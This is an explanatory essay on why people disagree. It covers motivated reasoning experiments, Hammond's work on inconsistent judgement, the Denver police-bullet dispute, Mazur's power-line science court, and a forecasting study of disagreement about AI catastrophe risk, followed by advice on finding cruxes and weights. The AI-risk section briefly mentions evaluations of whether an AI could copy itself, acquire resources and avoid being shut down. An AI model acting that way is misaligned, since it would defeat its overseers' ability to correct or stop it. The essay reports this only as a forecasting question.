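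People may also take their opinions from their party and find reasons afterwards. Party was by far the strongest predictor of opinions in Stantcheva's surveys, and she leaves open whether people's values shape their views on taxes or people adopt values that justify their party's position. Haaland and Roth tested one form of party influence by telling some of their 4,000 participants how far the parties differed on affirmative action. This did not change the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' views. The result is weak evidence against party loyalty as an explanation, since many participants probably already knew where the parties stood.

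### Whether values distort how people read evidence

The predictions about shared information assume that both sides read it in the same way. An influential 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper suggests they don't. According to *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998), the psychologists recruited 24 students who favoured the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. All 48 read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. One study compared different states, and the other compared the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. For half of the students, the researchers swapped which method produced which finding.

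Students thought the better method was whichever one supported their own view. After reading the same mixed evidence, students on each side said they had become more convinced. MacCoun describes a similar bias among experts. In a 1977 experiment, reviewers judged a manuscript's methods more favourably when its results suited their approach, even though the methods were identical. Reviewers who disliked the results were also more likely to notice an accidental misprint.

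MacCoun points out that doubting a surprising study can be reasonable if someone has good grounds for their existing belief. It is harder to justify becoming more certain after reading evidence that points both ways. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe how this result encouraged people to expect that shared information will polarise. But the students themselves reported how their views had changed, and there was no comparison group that read nothing, so the experiment could not show how their views would have changed without the studies.

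The legal scholar Dan Kahan developed the claim that values distort how people read evidence. Kahan and Donald Braman argued that people accept or reject research on gun control depending on whether it fits their cultural values, which they measured on two scales, from individualism to solidarity and from hierarchy to equality. In a later experiment, "Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government", Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans a table of results for a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective because the 223 stands out.

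Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as the results of banning people from carrying concealed handguns. Participants who were good with numbers usually did better, but their advantage was greater when the right answer suited their politics. Liberals and conservatives with strong numerical skills were therefore further apart than those with weak ones. If this were generally true, teaching people to analyse evidence could make factual disagreements worse.

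The claim that people with better numerical skills are more biased has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in a preregistered study in 2021, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested the claim on a large sample of Americans in 2023. Neither group found the effect. The simpler idea that people examine unwelcome results more critically has more support, including from the experiments MacCoun reviews.

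Even so, values may explain only a little of what people think about guns. In *Fact-free gun policy?*, a reply to Kahan and Braman, Cook accepts that culture influences views on gun control but notes that their cultural scales, together with characteristics such as religion and region, accounted for 8% of the variation. People also distinguish between policies. In surveys from the late 1990s, 81% of Americans wanted to limit handgun sales to one per person a month, while only about 37% favoured banning most people from owning handguns.

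The political scientist Alexander Coppock has the strongest evidence against the idea that information drives people apart. Coppock (2016) ran 20 survey experiments and found that people generally moved towards the information they received, whatever their ideology or initial opinion. The changes were small and mostly lasted at least ten days. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock concludes that people update "in the same direction by about the same amount". He told Yale Alumni Magazine that learning that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate may make both supporters and opponents favour them more, though the two groups will still disagree.

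The Democrats and Republicans who watched Stantcheva's videos responded in roughly this way. This suggests that the two sides read evidence in much the same way, but not why they still disagree. People with different priors would respond like this even if they had identical priorities. In the earlier example of attitudes to risk, two equally bold people started with credences of 0.2 and 0.8. The same evidence made both more confident but left them far apart, at about 0.43 and 0.92. After five independent pieces of evidence of that strength, their credences would be about 0.98 and more than 0.99.

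A single video or statistic provides little evidence, so disagreement that remains after a four-minute lesson might still shrink slowly with more evidence. Few experiments last long enough to find out. Experiments give stronger reason to think that priorities matter when they change a belief substantially but leave the opinion unchanged, as Stantcheva's video on economic costs did, than when they change both a little.

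### Disagreement caused by inconsistency

People can also disagree because their judgments are inconsistent, even when they share the same facts and priorities. From the 1960s, the American psychologist Kenneth Hammond studied pairs of people who wanted the same thing but still could not agree. He and the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer found that the two people often came to think alike but kept disagreeing because each became less consistent in their judgments.

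*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the design. Two people estimate something uncertain from several cues that are each only partly reliable, such as how high a river will rise given the rainfall and the amount of melting snow. Researchers either choose people who already rely on different cues or train them to do so, and don't tell them about the difference. One might have learned to rely on rainfall and the other on snow.

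The researchers then bring the pair together and ask them to cooperate on a series of new cases. In each case, both people see the same cues, make separate estimates and share them. If they disagree, they talk until they reach an answer they can both accept. Each then privately makes a new estimate, and the researchers reveal the correct answer, so both can see who was closer.

Over a series of cases, participants gave up their original rules and came to weigh the cues similarly. But they also applied their new rules less consistently, so one might weigh rainfall heavily in one case and lightly in the next. In Brehmer's 1976 analysis, this inconsistency caused more of the conflict than the remaining differences between their rules. Researchers found the same pattern with other kinds of participants and tasks.

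A formula from Hammond's work on individual judgement shows how this can happen. If we leave out a term that is usually small, it becomes:

agreement = similarity of the two rules × first person's consistency × second person's consistency

Agreement is the correlation between the two people's estimates. Similarity is the correlation between the estimates they would make if both followed their rules perfectly, and consistency is how closely a person's actual estimates match their own rule. These invented figures illustrate the result:

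| Stage | Similarity of rules | Consistency of each person | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before working together | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Afterwards | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Afterwards, if both had stayed consistent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The two people have resolved nearly all of their original difference, yet they agree hardly more than before. Neither would easily see this, because each knows only that the other has the same information and keeps giving different answers. Each may conclude that the other is stubborn or cares about something else.

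Dhami and Mumpower call this false disagreement, where people agree in principle but disagree in practice. The councillors could disagree in this way too. Suppose Adams and Baker both believe the bypass would score 2 on woodland, and both mean to use weights of 0.5 for journey time, 0.3 for woodland and 0.2 for cost. Baker does so, finds that the bypass loses by 5.8 to 5.7, and votes against it. Adams, working without a calculator, ends up using 0.52, 0.28 and 0.2. The bypass then wins by about 5.8 to 5.7, and Adams votes for it. An observer who knew that they accepted the same facts would infer that Adams cares more about journey time. But Adams meant to use the same weights as Baker, and might have voted the other way on another day.

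This weakens the residual claim, which assumes that people add up the merits correctly. It also makes studies of disagreement harder to interpret, because a researcher who measures people's factual beliefs and attributes the rest of their disagreement to priorities will mistake inconsistency for a difference in priorities. Some of the discounting experts whose recommended rate did not match their own answers to the Ramsey rule may have been inconsistent in this way.

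Researchers can detect inconsistency by giving people the same case twice, with enough other cases in between that they forget their first answer. Suppose two people share a rule, and each independently gives the wrong answer by that rule in 20% of close cases. They will disagree with each other in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of those cases, and each will disagree with their own earlier answer equally often. If two people disagree with each other much more often than with themselves, they probably have different rules. Their rules may differ because they have different beliefs about which cues predict the outcome, as in Hammond and Brehmer's experiments, rather than different values.

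Conversely, people with different rules can give the same answers when the cues tend to go together, which Hammond and Mumpower called false agreement. If every road that saved time also spared woodland, Adams and Baker would vote together for years without learning that they had different priorities.

Hammond and Brehmer wrote a computer program, later called POLICY, to help people see what they disagreed about. It displayed each person's weights and let them try out changes. Hammond and other colleagues found that such feedback made conflict shrink faster. The judgements in these experiments are simpler than most political ones, and the experiments don't show how much disagreement outside the laboratory comes from inconsistency.

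Inconsistency probably explains more of the disagreement between individuals than between large groups. Random lapses push some people towards a policy and others away from it, so they largely cancel out in a group's average. They might explain why two councillors with the same outlook voted differently, but not why 92% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans in Stantcheva's survey thought that money and wealth should be more evenly distributed.

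## Disputes in which facts and priorities were separated

Hammond also applied his ideas outside the laboratory, to a dispute over police ammunition in Denver. In that dispute, and in later ones over power lines and the dangers of artificial intelligence, outsiders asked the two sides what they believed about the facts and kept those answers separate from what each side wanted done. A single dispute can show whether people can separate the two and how much of their disagreement is left when they do, but not how often priorities cause disagreement.

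### Police bullets in Denver

In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, arguing that they did too little to stop a wounded person from firing back. Its chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, claiming it would flatten on impact and so stop people more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. The Denver Public Library's *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) is a law proposed during the dispute. Both sides argued at public hearings and looked for ballistics experts to support them.

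Dhami and Mumpower explain that the disputants argued for or against particular bullets, which hid whether they disagreed about what a police bullet should do or about what each bullet did. Politicians were making ballistics judgments they were not qualified to make, and ballistics experts were making policy judgments poorly.

Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman, who reported the case in *Science* in 1976, gave each group the questions it was competent to answer. They asked policy makers which effects of a bullet mattered and settled on three: how well it stops the person it hits from returning fire, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each effect, without being asked which one the police should use. Hammond and Adelman weighted the effects equally and combined the weights with the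 ratings, much as the two councillors did with their bypass scores.

One bullet stopped people more effectively than the old one, was less likely to cause serious injury and was less dangerous to bystanders. The police department and the city council both accepted it, and the police began using it.

A bullet could improve on every count because it can make a wide wound without penetrating far. Stopping power depends largely on how wide the entry wound is, while the danger to bystanders depends largely on how far the bullet penetrates.

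This also means that the choice between the old bullet and the new one didn't depend on how anyone weighed stopping power against injuries. An officer who cared almost entirely about stopping power and a campaigner who cared almost entirely about injuries both had reason to prefer the new bullet. The two sides may well have had different priorities, but the case doesn't show that these caused their disagreement. They had been arguing without an agreed set of ratings, and had considered fewer options than were available.

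Weights did matter in choosing among the possible replacements, and so did the way Hammond and Adelman divided up the effects. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell almost exactly together. If someone weights three effects equally and two of them always go together, those two can outweigh the third. The scores in this table are invented to show how much difference that could make. Higher scores are better, so a high score for injury means serious injury is unlikely.

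| Bullet | Stopping power | Injury | Bystanders | Total with three equal weights | Total if injury and bystanders share half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| X | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Bullet Y ranks above the old bullet whatever weights are used. It ranks above bullet X if injury and risk to bystanders count as two separate considerations, but below X if they count as one. Either way of counting could be described as equal weighting.

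In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, which discusses the Denver case, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that adding up the relevant measures with equal weights predicts outcomes such as students' later grades better than expert intuition does. Those predictions can be checked against the grades students eventually get, but no later event could show how much stopping power is worth a given risk of injury. The equal weights in Denver were therefore a compromise between people's priorities, and the accuracy of equal weights in predicting grades doesn't show that the compromise was right.

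The account of the case comes from the two people who intervened and from later admirers of Hammond's work. With no comparison city, we can't tell whether the council would have found a similar bullet without them. Still, the case shows that officials and experts could divide the work in this way during a heated public dispute, and that both sides could accept the result. Hammond continued to argue, in *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, that failing to separate fact from value wastes knowledge and causes "unnecessary dispute". Denver is a good example of that, but an unusually favourable one, because the best option left so little to disagree about.

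### Choosing what to measure

One objection is that choosing the three effects was itself a value judgement, because someone had to decide that only stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders mattered.

Thacher (2014), in *Perils of Value Neutrality*, makes a similar objection to research on another part of police work. In 1995 researchers filmed 15,141 stretches of street in Chicago, each covering one side of a block, to find out whether disorder leads to serious crime. About 90% of the social disorder they recorded fell into the category "adults loitering or congregating". Their coding manual defined this as any group of three or more adults who were not waiting for a bus.

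Chicago had a law against gang loitering at the time, which the courts struck down because it covered so much innocent behaviour. Yet it was narrower than the researchers' definition of loitering, since it required at least one member of the group to be a known gang member. The urbanist William Whyte even thought that groups of three were a good sign in a public place. The researchers concluded that cracking down on disorder was largely misguided as a way of fighting crime. Thacher replies that they had at most shown something about streets where many people stand around. He argues that the police are supposed to make people in public places behave acceptably, not to clear them away, so the study measured the wrong thing.

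The ballistics experts' ratings could have hidden similar decisions. Someone had to decide how bad a wound must be to count as serious, and whether injuring an armed attacker should count against a bullet as much as injuring someone the police shot by mistake. The list also made no allowance for people who objected to hollow-point bullets because they were outlawed and would reject them whatever their ratings.

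But Hammond and Adelman took the list from policy makers and did not claim it was a scientific finding. Adelman's later account of the method assigns value judgements to policy makers and factual judgements to technical experts. When a council chooses the criteria in public, people can openly criticise it for leaving something out. Thacher's objection is more serious for a study like the one in Chicago, where the researchers chose the definition and presented the result as a fact about disorder.

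In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a chapter written with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, the sociologist Allan Mazur argues that the separation doesn't need to be complete. A factual statement can contain values without causing trouble if all sides share them, as everyone in Denver presumably agreed that shooting a bystander was bad, or if they are too slight to affect the decision. On this view, a referee needs to remove only the values that the two sides disagree about.

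### Refereeing between scientists over power lines

Mazur wanted to know whether a referee could narrow factual disagreements between scientists who were already enemies. He was interested in the *science court*, a proposed procedure in which scientists from each side of a controversy would argue about the facts before a panel of scientific judges, who would report on the facts and leave the policy to others. Before any hearing, a referee would collect each side's factual claims, find out which ones both accepted, and try to reduce their differences. Mazur found it disturbing that so little was known about whether anyone could do this, since the two sides would usually be hostile and the referee would have no power over them.

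He tried it on a controversy over very high-voltage power lines, which citizens' groups opposed in upstate New York and Minnesota. Some objections were about health, because the lines produce electric and magnetic fields. But farmers also resented utility companies' power to force them to sell land, and some people objected that the lines would encourage the building of nuclear power plants. In Minnesota, protesters clashed with the national guardsmen protecting the construction sites.

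Marino and Becker, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, New York, were the leading scientific critics of the lines. Mazur wrote to them and to four experts who had argued that the fields were not hazardous, asking for help listing the disputed facts. Only Marino and Becker wrote lists. Mazur passed their first one to the other side, collected the criticisms, and sent a revised version back for comment.

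The first list made three claims:

- The fields can cause biological effects in people.
- The fields around high-voltage lines are likely to cause such effects.
- Nobody can show that any likely effect is harmless.

Most of the experts on the other side called the list vague and untestable. To refute the first claim, they would have had to show that the fields cannot cause any biological effect, and there are too many possible effects to check. The second claim gave no standard for "likely". The third put the burden of proof on those who thought the lines were safe, who would have had to prove that no hazard existed.

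Mazur uses apple juice to illustrate how hard some claims are to disprove. If someone claims that drinking five gallons of it a year is harmful, researchers can only report that they have found no harm so far, however many illnesses they check. A science court that says so may leave the public more worried about apple juice than before. A claim that looks precise can also be hard to disprove. One opponent of supersonic aircraft proposed that a science court consider whether their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent". Even a tiny reduction would make that claim true.

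Mazur doesn't think scientists usually make such claims to deceive. An expert with few resources who opposes an established position is under pressure to state their case in a way that gives the other side little chance to refute it.

The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker believed that one of the opposing experts thought weak fields could not have any biological effect, and they had written the first claim partly to answer this. The expert told Mazur that he did not believe this. The two sides had been arguing since 1974 with almost no direct contact, and nobody had asked them to compare their positions point by point.

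### Making the claims testable

Marino and Becker's second list was much more specific. They claimed that people exposed for as little as five years to the fields of a 765-kilovolt line of a stated design would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, biological stress, the working of the nervous and cardiovascular systems, and behaviour. For each, they gave examples of what researchers could measure, such as height, blood pressure, brain waves and reaction time. A researcher could refute the claim by comparing the two groups and showing that they differed no more than chance would explain.

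Two of the four opposing experts now found the claim clear enough to judge and thought it false for humans. A third still considered it almost impossible to judge. He suggested specifying the strength of the field and the length of exposure more exactly, and giving a complete list of measurements so that Marino and Becker couldn't respond to a negative result by proposing new ones. The fourth did not comment.

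This critic was right to want more, and there was a problem in the opposite direction too. The list names about eighteen measurements. Researchers commonly call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If the fields did nothing at all, and the eighteen measurements were independent of one another, the probability of finding at least one significant difference would still be

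1 − 0.95^18 ≈ 0.60

So the first list was nearly impossible to refute, but the second would have been easy to confirm by accident. Mazur noted that the parties should also agree on significance levels. They would have needed to agree on how many differences counted as an effect, too. That decision depends partly on whether someone thinks a false alarm or a missed danger is worse, so the test would still have involved some of the dispute over values.

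Even so, Mazur reasonably considered the exercise a success, because it produced claims that experts could investigate without deciding whether to build the lines or how much risk the public should accept. Settling those claims would still require a study of exposed people, and the experts continued to disagree about what it would find.

### Why the experts refused to debate

Once the factual disagreement was clear, the four experts who thought the lines safe would not take part in a science court. One thought the adversarial procedure was "anti-science", and one called Marino's arguments sophistic. Others worried that a public hearing might give Marino's claims undeserved credibility, "go wrong", or contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences and so disrupt the country's electricity supply.

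Mazur concluded that many technical controversies are primarily disputes about political goals, in which the truth of the scientific claims is secondary. People who favour building something have little reason to enter a debate that is more likely to help their opponents. He expected that a science court's report would probably not change the positions of people already involved.

The refusal is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Experts who sincerely believe the other side's science is bad may refuse to debate it to avoid giving it publicity, and some of these experts gave that reason. Their refusal shows that they cared about the outcome, but not that they would have kept the same view of the power lines if they had come to believe the fields made people ill. Mazur couldn't find out, because nobody did the study that might have changed their minds. He acted independently during the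 exchange, but he later wrote it up with Marino and Becker, who had been on one side of it.

The political goals he mentions also differ from priorities. A utility that wants its line and a farmer who wants to keep a field have conflicting interests, like the union and the company in Stevenson's example.

Mazur thought the facts mattered a great deal to people who were not activists. If a science court found real grounds to doubt the safety of adding fluoride to drinking water, he expected many people who had not yet taken a side to join the opposition. If it found no basis for the health objections to power lines, he expected support for building them to grow as electricity became scarcer. Because the factual claim would be a crux for these people, the same controversy can be mostly about facts for the public and mostly about something else for the activists. A researcher who interviewed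 only the activists would therefore reach a different conclusion about the dispute than one who interviewed only the public.

### Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk

The third case concerned a single factual question, and the participants were willing to cooperate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, it lasted four months and involved 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The two groups disagreed widely about several dangers, including AI.

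The Forecasting Research Institute then looked for the cause of the disagreement about AI in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) summarises the project, which Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and others ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed. The "concerned" group consisted of experts on AI or other threats to humanity, and the "sceptical" group was mostly superforecasters.

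Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100. The median forecast was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. These forecasts are from 2023 and may not reflect what such people think now.

Both groups read and discussed each other's arguments, and neither moved much towards the other. They also searched together for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might bring them closer, such as whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

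A question can be important to both sides and still be expected to close very little of the gap between them. This table uses invented figures, roughly the size of the study's, to show how two forecasters might respond to such a question.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptical forecaster | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer will be yes | 30% | 10% | |
| Catastrophe forecast now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
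| Forecast if the answer is yes | 27% | 0.55% | 26.45 |
| Forecast if the answer is no | 17% | 0.05% | 16.95 |

Each forecaster expects their own forecast to stay the same on average, because anyone who expected it to rise or fall would already have changed it. For the concerned forecaster, 0.3 × 27 + 0.7 × 17 = 20. But the concerned forecaster expects the sceptic's forecast to rise on average from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the sceptic expects the concerned forecaster's to fall from 20% to 18%. The concerned forecaster therefore expects an average gap of 19.8 points, and the sceptic expects one of 17.9. The midpoint of these is about one point less than the present gap of 19.9, a reduction of around 5%.

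The size of the reduction also depends on how we measure the gap. If the answer is yes, the gap in the table widens from 19.9 points to 26.45, but the ratio of the concerned forecaster's figure to the sceptic's falls from 200 to about 49. The sceptic's figure has risen more than fivefold, a far larger proportional change than the concerned forecaster's, but this barely shows in percentage points. The institute's 5% is therefore a good measure of how far apart the two groups would remain, but it is of little use for judging how much the sceptics could learn.

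### Why the forecasters stayed apart

Rosenberg and his colleagues considered several explanations and found little support for the idea that the participants had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried hard enough. The two groups' different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much either, which is why questions that would be answered by 2030 closed so little of the gap.

The groups were closer when asked about the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement was thus about how soon AI might do great damage and how complete the damage would be. Many sceptics thought AI might do serious harm but would probably not destroy humanity within the century.

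The researchers attributed much of the rest of the disagreement to different worldviews. The sceptics tended to start from how rare such catastrophes are and how slowly the world usually changes, and they wanted strong evidence for a prediction that departed so far from this. The concerned participants thought machines more capable than people would change the world so much that the past was a poor guide. The institute published its findings in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

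This looks like a difference in priors. Odds are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The concerned group's odds were 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, and the sceptics' were 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988, or about 0.0012, so they differed by a factor of roughly 208. If the two groups interpreted all the evidence in the same way, their prior odds must have differed by the same factor. To reach 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if it is, would be slightly more than enough. But it is difficult to find such evidence that both groups would accept before the century is well advanced.

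Priorities don't obviously explain this kind of disagreement. The question was how likely a catastrophe was, not how bad it would be or how much people should give up to prevent it. Someone who thought extinction was the worst possible outcome and someone who thought it was only very bad could both put its probability at 20%.

Priorities could still have influenced the forecasts indirectly. The participants were giving probabilities, as Jeffrey recommended, rather than accepting or rejecting a claim, so the sceptics' demand for strong evidence need not have been a high threshold of proof. Caution would change a probability only if it had already shaped the person's prior, as Pettigrew describes, or if the person had confused the probability with the threshold. People who had spent their careers on threats to humanity may also have been quicker to see them, and people known for accurate forecasts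 may have been reluctant to make an extreme one. The study can't rule out these explanations, but they concern how the participants formed their beliefs, and nothing suggests that the two groups valued human survival differently.

With only 22 participants, chosen for their disagreement, the study can't show how common such disputes are. It shows that well-informed people can discuss a factual question for weeks, in good faith and with help, and still give estimates more than a hundredfold apart. Their disagreement persisted without coming from different priorities, or at least there is no evidence that priorities caused it.

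A difference of this size can also lead to opposite conclusions about policy even when people share the same priorities. Suppose that two people agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, but one thinks it has a 20% chance of happening and the other thinks 0.12%. If they judge precautions as the householders judged the flood barrier, and each precaution would remove the danger entirely, they will disagree about every precaution that costs between 0.12% and 20% of the loss. The second person would want all the precautions the first one wants only if they thought the catastrophe was about 167 times as bad as the first person does.

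## The advice: common ground first, then priorities

People can argue for years without finding out what they disagree about. Marino and Becker, for example, spent part of their dispute over power lines attacking a claim that their opponent did not hold. Philosophers, decision analysts and negotiation researchers have each worked on part of this problem, and we can combine their advice into five steps:

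1. Check that the parties mean the same thing by their words.
2. Restate the other side's view and list the points of agreement.
3. Find the cruxes and settle the factual ones.
4. Find out each side's weights by asking what they would give up for what.
5. Trade across issues that matter more to one side than to the other.

Words and facts come before priorities because people can't say what they would give up until they know what each option would do. Someone who says no road is worth losing the wood may be imagining a loss the road wouldn't cause. Nobody seems to have tested the five steps together. The evidence for the separate steps ranges from controlled experiments to the impressions of people who teach them.

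### Check the words

In a hypothetical example from an OUPblog article, Charles tells his colleague Danielle that Ed is helpful and efficient, and Danielle says that he is neither. Then Charles asks whether they mean the same Ed, and it turns out that they were describing different men, both accurately.

Disputes about ordinary words are harder to spot. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), takes an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that the answer depends on what "going round" means, and once people see this, they have nothing left to argue about. The man goes round the squirrel if the phrase means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it,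 then beside it and behind it.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His test is to ban the word and see whether they still disagree. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree, without using "murderer", about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, so their dispute is not just verbal. If the dispute is about whether Pluto is a planet, they will probably have nothing left to disagree about except how astronomers should use the word "planet".

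The councillors who scored the replanted wood differently could replace the word "woodland" with two terms, "tree-covered land" and "ancient woodland". They would then agree that the bypass and the replanting would leave the area of tree-covered land unchanged but destroy twelve hectares of ancient woodland. Baker's low score and Adams's higher one would turn out to reflect how much each cares about ancient woodland. The council could make ancient woodland a separate criterion, and the councillors would then disagree about its weight rather than the scores.

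A dispute about a word can still be worth having. The meaning of "marriage" or "torture" in a law affects what happens to people, and someone has to decide it. People who can't restate their disagreement are not necessarily arguing about words, either. Suppose one person thinks an act is right if it fits certain duties, and another thinks it is right if it has the best results. If they stop using "right", they will talk about what people "ought" to do, and if they stop using that too, they may have no words left for their dispute. Chalmers thinks they still really disagree. He calls such disputes bedrock, because the concept is too basic to explain in simpler terms.

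Mistaking a real dispute for a verbal one can therefore do harm. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. Someone who wrongly says "we only disagree about words" would end a real dispute without settling it. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* adds that anyone who calls a careful philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof.

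### Restate the other side's view

The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport proposed rules for debate in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), drawing on the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Rogers thought people defend themselves against opinions that feel threatening, and no longer need to once they feel understood. Rapoport advised debaters to state the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction before answering it. They should then say under what conditions the position would be correct, and look for similarities between themselves and the opponent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later added that debaters should mention anything they have learned from the other side and list points of agreement, especially ones most people don't share.

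Adams might tell Baker, "You think the wood took centuries to grow and that no planting scheme can replace it in our lifetimes, so you would rather put up with the traffic." Baker can confirm or correct this. Adams might add that Baker would be right if traffic were about to fall anyway.

Listing points of agreement is useful as well as polite, because a belief is common ground only if each side knows the other holds it. Both councillors may believe the bypass would cut journeys by twelve minutes, but each may waste time defending the figure in case the other doubts it.

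The evidence for this step is mixed. In the 1960s and 1970s, Morton Deutsch, David Johnson and other psychologists ran experiments on role reversal, in which each side presents the other's position. Whether it helped people understand each other, change their minds or reach agreement depended on the issue and the situation.

Even sympathetic readers doubted that people could follow this advice. Wood (1961), in *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper*, agreed with the principles but thought them hard to apply even in a debate between two people under favourable conditions. Rapoport concluded during the Vietnam War that his approach was mostly irrelevant to opposing a government at war. Richard Young, who helped to bring Rapoport's rules into writing courses, pointed out in 1992 that people need them most when they are angriest, and so least willing to follow them. He thought that a mediator might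 help then, as Rogers had suggested in 1951. Mazur did something similar when he carried claims and criticisms between the power-line scientists.

### Find the cruxes

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique for finding cruxes. Two people who disagree about a claim look for a *double crux*, a second claim they also disagree about, where either person would change their mind about the first claim if they changed their mind about the second. In CFAR's example, one person thinks middle-school pupils should wear uniforms and the other disagrees. The supporter believes uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the opponent thinks this is wishful thinking. They have found a double crux if the supporter would give up on uniforms on learning that they have no such effect,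 and the opponent would accept them on learning that they do.

CFAR advises both people to list their cruxes separately before comparing them, so that neither copies the other. It also recommends narrowing the question. For example, "How much of our next $10,000 should we spend on research?" is easier to answer than "Is research more important than advertising?" People who can't say why they hold a view can try describing the better world they expect it to bring about.

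The woodland score is a double crux for the two councillors only when they have the same weights, and they can then hire an ecologist. If their weights differ and they find no double crux among the other facts, they probably disagree about priorities, or perhaps about how to interpret evidence.

Failing to find a single crux is not enough to show this, since a conclusion may depend on several facts at once. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, Adams would still want the bypass if only its journey time score fell from 9 to 6.5, or only its woodland or cost score fell to 0. If all three fell, the bypass would total 4.55 against 4.7 for no bypass, and Adams would vote no. CFAR allows for such cases too, and advises someone with eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, to say so and carry on.

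The evidence that this technique works is weak. CFAR acknowledged that its methods for finding cruxes were the weakest part of its teaching, and it asked readers to send in anecdotes. Duncan Sabien's later handbook version, *Double Crux*, is labeled "Preliminary/tentative". The closest thing to a systematic trial is the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people searched for cruxes for weeks, and answering even one of the best would have closed only about 5% of the gap. Part of any benefit may come simply from people examining a question together instead of trying to win.

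The technique also suits factual disputes better than disputes about priorities. CFAR asks participants to believe that almost any well-defined question has a clear-cut answer, and its examples include whether orange is a better colour than green. It tells them to discuss what they could observe rather than what is good or bad. That is sensible advice for finding out what a road would do, but people who follow it too closely might keep looking for a fact that settles how much a wood is worth. They should stop when each side can say it would keep its conclusion whatever the answers to the remaining factual questions, within the range both think plausible.

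### Ask what each side would give up

Asking people how important each criterion is is a poor way to find out their weights, because the importance of journey time depends on whether two minutes or twenty are at stake. The decision researchers Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people who rate importance in the abstract adjust their ratings too little when the range of possible outcomes changes.

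Decision analysts use *swing weighting* to avoid this. They ask people to imagine the worst outcome on every criterion and choose the one they would most like to swing from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points, and people score the others relative to it. For the bypass, the worst case is that journeys stay slow and the council fells the wood and spends the money. Suppose each point on the journey-time scale stands for two minutes, so the bypass, with a score of 9 against 3, saves twelve minutes. Adams would most like to save those twelve minutes, and Baker to keep the wood.

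| Swing | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Save twelve minutes a journey | 100 | 29 |
| Keep the wood | 33 | 100 |
| Keep the money | 12 | 24 |
| Total for the bypass (time only) | 100 | 29 |
| Total for no bypass (wood and money) | 45 | 124 |

These points follow from the councillors' original weights. The options differ by 6 points on journey time, 7 on woodland and 5 on cost. For Adams, those differences are worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Adams's column comes from multiplying all three values by the same number, so that the largest becomes 100.

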